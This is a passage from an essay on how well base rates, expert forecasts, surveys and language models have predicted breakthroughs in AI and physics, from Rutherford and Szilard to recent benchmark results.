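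A related objection is that Davidson's basic model makes AGI more likely to have arrived in 1956 than in any single year since, although nobody then had the computers or most of the ideas. He therefore also tried a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within 100 years at 25 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. Because the 100-year total was fixed, lowering the probability in the early years raised it in later ones.

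That model assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. The result is very different if a forecaster knows how many are missing. Under Laplace's rule, an achievement sought without success since 1956 had a 20 per cent chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. If three independent achievements were missing, the chance of getting all three in that period was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Davidson left this out of his main estimate because it requires an opinion about how far AI has come. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about how far it has come.

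### What a base rate ignores

Davidson asked readers to imagine someone who had gone into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learned only how much time, labour and computation had gone into AI, and whether AGI existed yet. In 2021 Davidson thought that relying on such limited information made his near-term figures too high, because anyone who looked at current systems could see they were far from AGI.

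The same omission may now have the opposite effect. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. In the five years before that date, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to solving some research-level mathematics problems and carrying out long programming tasks. The isolated person would know only that research effort had grown and that five more years had passed without AGI, and would become less confident that AGI was near.

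Past rates are still a useful starting point, because an impressive demonstration can make people forget how long hard problems usually take. We can use Bayes' rule to combine these rates with evidence from today's systems. If past rates give a 4.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, the odds are about 1 to 21. If today's systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't, the odds become 10 to 21, or a chance of about 32 per cent. If they are only three times as likely, the chance is about 13 per cent.

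There is no past record from which to calculate that factor of ten or three. Forecasters have to estimate it from people's understanding of what present systems lack, or from expert surveys, which in 2021 gave higher probabilities than Davidson's. His method is most helpful to someone who knows nothing about modern AI. The more a forecaster trusts other evidence, the less the choice between 1/300 and 1/100 matters.

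## How expert predictions of breakthroughs have fared

Forecasts based on past rates leave out nearly everything specialists know about their field, so the obvious alternative is to ask the specialists. Some have been famously wrong, but those cases are a biased sample. A fair test should also include forecasts that weren't chosen for being wrong.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that atoms would not be a useful source of power. The next day *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, carried a cable about the speech dated 11 September in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

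Rutherford was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and very few protons reach a nucleus. A proton in such a machine might carry half a million electronvolts of energy, and a lithium nucleus that absorbs one releases about 17 million, or 34 times as much. But if only one proton in a hundred million hits a nucleus, the reactions release about a three-millionth of the energy the machine used. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) therefore calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context. Europhysics News (2011) also says it was true of single reactions, but that useful power needed a chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more.

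Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and then thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron would become two, then four, and after 80 rounds more than a trillion trillion.

Popular accounts date this idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the exact timing is disputed. Szilard later remembered only that the meeting must have been in August, September or October. He may well have had the idea within a day of the speech, but nobody has established that he did.

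Szilard also did not know which element would work. Wellerstein finds that most of his 1934 patent describes a device that would have failed because it relied on beryllium and on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme until the discovery of fission in December 1938 provided a reaction that could work. Szilard was then unusually well prepared to see what fission made possible. The first reactor started up nine years after Rutherford's speech.

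Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on what he said. In one newspaper's version, he was speaking only of the means and knowledge available at the time, which makes the statement true. In a later biography, he adds that physicists were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy from atoms, which was wrong. Backreaction also describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the possibility. If so, the remark wasn't an honest forecast, but Jenkin's argument is hard to confirm.

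Rutherford knew as much as anyone about what existing methods could do, but that knowledge was a poor guide to whether someone would find a different method. He had even reminded the same audience that Lord Kelvin, speaking in Leicester in 1907, had called the atom indestructible.

### Two early forecasts in AI

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the opposite mistake. Simon gave their joint address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and it was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the following ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces.

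| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that people had posed |
| A computer will write music that critics value | In the 1990s David Cope's programs imitated Bach well enough to fool listeners, but critics disagreed about the music's worth |
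| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Still not true |

Simon and Newell had working programs, including their own Logic Theorist, but Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". They were right that a machine could beat the best chess player, but it took 40 years instead of ten. Their predictions also involved different kinds of change. Better machines could win at chess, but the fourth prediction required psychologists to change how they wrote theories.

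The other well-known example is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), which proposed that a team of summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build "a significant part of a visual system". This plan was narrower than the one in a popular story, in which MIT researchers expected a student to solve computer vision in a summer. In July the system was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the team would move on to busier surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

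That was still far too ambitious. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) described vision work in detail more than two years later. By the end of 1970 an MIT robot could look at a simple structure of blocks and build a copy, so the July goal took roughly four years. Naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs took much longer. Brooks says neural networks took over image labelling in 2012, 46 years after the memo. Papert's team had divided the problem sensibly into parts, but they could not know how hard each part was until they tried it.

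### A collection of 95 forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is a more systematic study of AI forecasts. Two researchers had searched the literature back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare these, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single date.

"How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts contradicted one another widely, and that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made. It found no support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. It also concluded that experts' forecasts looked the same as everyone else's, a widely repeated result that came from a mistake.

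AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument, so several people, including Brooks and Schmidhuber, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures using the forecasters' occupations.

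| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although they are small. The difference does not show which group is most accurate, because counting the failures so far will always make early dates look worse. A forecast from 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 1990 has already failed, while one for 2050 can't fail for another 24 years.

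AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes this kind of selection as plausible, and adds that optimistic forecasts are more likely to get published. It concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

### Surveys of researchers

A survey avoids some of this bias by putting the same questions to a defined group, including people who would not have published a forecast. In 2016 AI Impacts and academic colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do specific tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the answers. By his count, the researchers had expected machines to be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and machines could do ten.

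Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. Moving all their dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor, to 0.29.

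The researchers' overall timing was therefore good. They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first, since answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25. Levermore could count only public achievements.

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 predicted that the best model would solve 12.7 per cent of the problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50.3 per cent. AI experts had underestimated progress even more.

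Expected dates for human-level AI have also moved. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites an earlier poll in which the median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2050. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and AI Impacts has since moved it to 2042. The 13-year shift in a single year shows that the forecast was not very firm. Still, the date has been getting nearer, rather than staying 20 years away as the old joke about human-level AI has it.

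The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the year of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that answers vary substantially with the framing. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. The two conditions are nearly the same, so many respondents can't have had a settled view of either.

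Experts also disagree about much more specific events. The same review cites a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter at 30 per cent. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. One event can't refute a 30 per cent forecast, but the cautious experts will look badly wrong if the solution holds up.

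### Whether human-level AI needs new ideas

Forecasters who think existing methods are enough can extend current trends, but those who think an idea is missing have to guess when someone will have it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

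The survey took place when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have meant different things by "current approaches". The majority would be wrong if a company built AGI by adding only more data and computation to the methods of early 2025. That test is hard to apply because companies rarely publish their methods in full.

LeCun has made the most specific argument that AI is missing ideas. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he argues that prediction works for text because the number of possible next words is limited. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give each one a probability. But a greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No model can list a probability for every possible next frame of a video, and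 most of the detail is unpredictable anyway.

LeCun therefore wants systems to predict a simplified description of what happens next. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, ignoring the individual molecules. In his proposed design, one network learns to produce the description and another learns to predict how it will change. However, the networks can learn to describe everything the same way, which makes prediction easy but useless.

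He also thinks a machine needs a model of how its actions change the world, so that it can plan in situations it has never met. Training a language model on experts' answers can't cover every situation, because there are always more questions than answers to train on.

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if a system that learned mainly by predicting tokens could plan reliably in unfamiliar physical surroundings, for example as a robot doing housework in a home it had never seen. But he already does not count systems that generate many answers and pick the best as "pure" language models. If every improvement moves a system out of that category, no result can count against his argument. He has also misjudged prediction before, expecting it to succeed first with video, and admits he was surprised by how well it worked for text.

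In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 ImageNet network and later a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought that models generalised far worse than people and that nobody yet knew how to fix it. This would matter because, as one commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued, an AI agent that needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task is not useful in the way that an employee who needs five or ten is. It would count against Sutskever's view if a model trained by known methods learned unfamiliar skills from about as few examples as a person needs.

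Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position in between. In December 2025 he said that scaling would be at least a key part of an AGI system and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. His view is reasonable but hard to test, because the number of breakthroughs depends on how large an advance must be to count as one. Building AGI without any new idea would still count against his view, as would a decade in which several major breakthroughs arrived but AGI did not.

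People who think existing methods are enough argue mainly from how well those methods have worked so far. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter points to the progress from simple chatbots to models that search the web, reason at length and carry out long tasks, and thinks sceptics should explain why progress would stop there. Others in the discussion reply that a released model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't keep learning as an employee does. Some of them think a model that keeps learning would need a different design from the start. Their opponents suspect that companies could get models to keep learning with current methods, but have little commercial reason to try while they replace their models every few months.

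Optimists would have to reconsider if AI stopped improving for several years while companies kept adding computation, or if companies made a serious effort at continual learning and failed. One reader's fallback argument is that the companies would then turn all their researchers to finding a new approach. That would increase the effort, but nobody could say how soon it would succeed. Szilard knew in 1934 what kind of element he needed, but fission wasn't discovered until more than four years later.

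Part of the dispute is about what counts as a breakthrough. Someone who said in 2023 that language models needed another breakthrough could claim that reasoning models were it, while a person who thought existing methods were enough could describe the same models as language models with more reinforcement learning.

### What the latest results say about these forecasts

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, is relevant to several of these arguments because it puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score at release was 0.50 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. It reached 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's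 own methods of managing the model's memory, but that figure isn't comparable with its score under standard conditions.

This is evidence against the prediction that AI systems would take many years to cope with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that no new idea was needed, because outsiders don't know everything that went into Astra. The environments are also simulations with fixed rules, so LeCun could object that they leave out the unpredictable detail of the physical world. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

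In June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the arrival of AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These underestimates are better evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities than about forecasts of new theory. Forecasters can plot benchmark scores and extend the trend, and companies can raise the scores by spending more on computation and training. Forecasters also find out within months whether a prediction was right, and can adjust the next one. Physicists in August 1933 had no rising score to show that they were close to a chain reaction. Anyone who could have described the missing idea well enough to predict when it would arrive would already have had most of it.

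For the same reason, experts who expected scores to rise more slowly than they did aren't necessarily too pessimistic about how soon a theory of deep learning will arrive. Simon, Kunin and colleagues' hope that theorists will solve ten open problems within a decade is a forecast about theory, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is very little evidence for it.

### Language models as forecasters

AI systems might predict breakthroughs better than human experts, since they have read far more. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* tested this with six models and 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results cover advances that became public after each model's training data ended. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen, when it would happen and which method would achieve it, and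 to propose a method of their own.

| Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the successful method from four | 43% to 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether the advance would happen | 45% to 53% correct | 57% by always answering "no" |
| Say when it would happen | Median error 4 to 26 months too late | |

GPT-5.4 was best at choosing a method from a list. When it had to propose one without a list, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done. The models could often recognise a good idea that someone else had written down, which is easier than predicting it.

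The design of the yes-or-no questions may make the models look worse than they are. Each false statement was an altered version of a true one. In one pair, a model had to judge whether certain drugs would strengthen the effects of opioids in mice, and then whether related drugs would fail to do so. A forecaster could understand the field well and still have no basis for choosing between such details.

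The other problem is hindsight selection. The questions about dates covered only advances that had already happened. Suppose ten projects look equally promising, but one takes a year and the other nine take ten years each. A forecaster who predicts ten years for each project will be right nine times out of ten. But a test limited to advances from the first two years will include only the quick project, so the forecaster's prediction will seem nine years too late.

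One question avoids this problem because its answer was still unknown when the models answered. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6 per cent, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83 per cent. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. A single question is weak evidence, but the models erred in the same direction as the human experts did on MATH.

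People did better than one of the models, GPT-4o, in a separate comparison on 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material, they answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so this doesn't show that people would beat the best current ones. Many of the advances were also already public when the participants answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but they may still have picked up hints.

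The six models dated advances in AI more accurately than those in most other fields. Their average score for dates was 0.48 in AI, compared with 0.27 in biology and 0.24 in physics, on a scale where 1 is the exact month and an error of seven months scores about 0.5. Yet they chose the right method only 53 per cent of the time in AI, compared with 64 per cent in biology. The AI questions drew partly on benchmark records, which tend to follow trends, so a model could predict roughly when a score would rise without identifying the method that would raise it.
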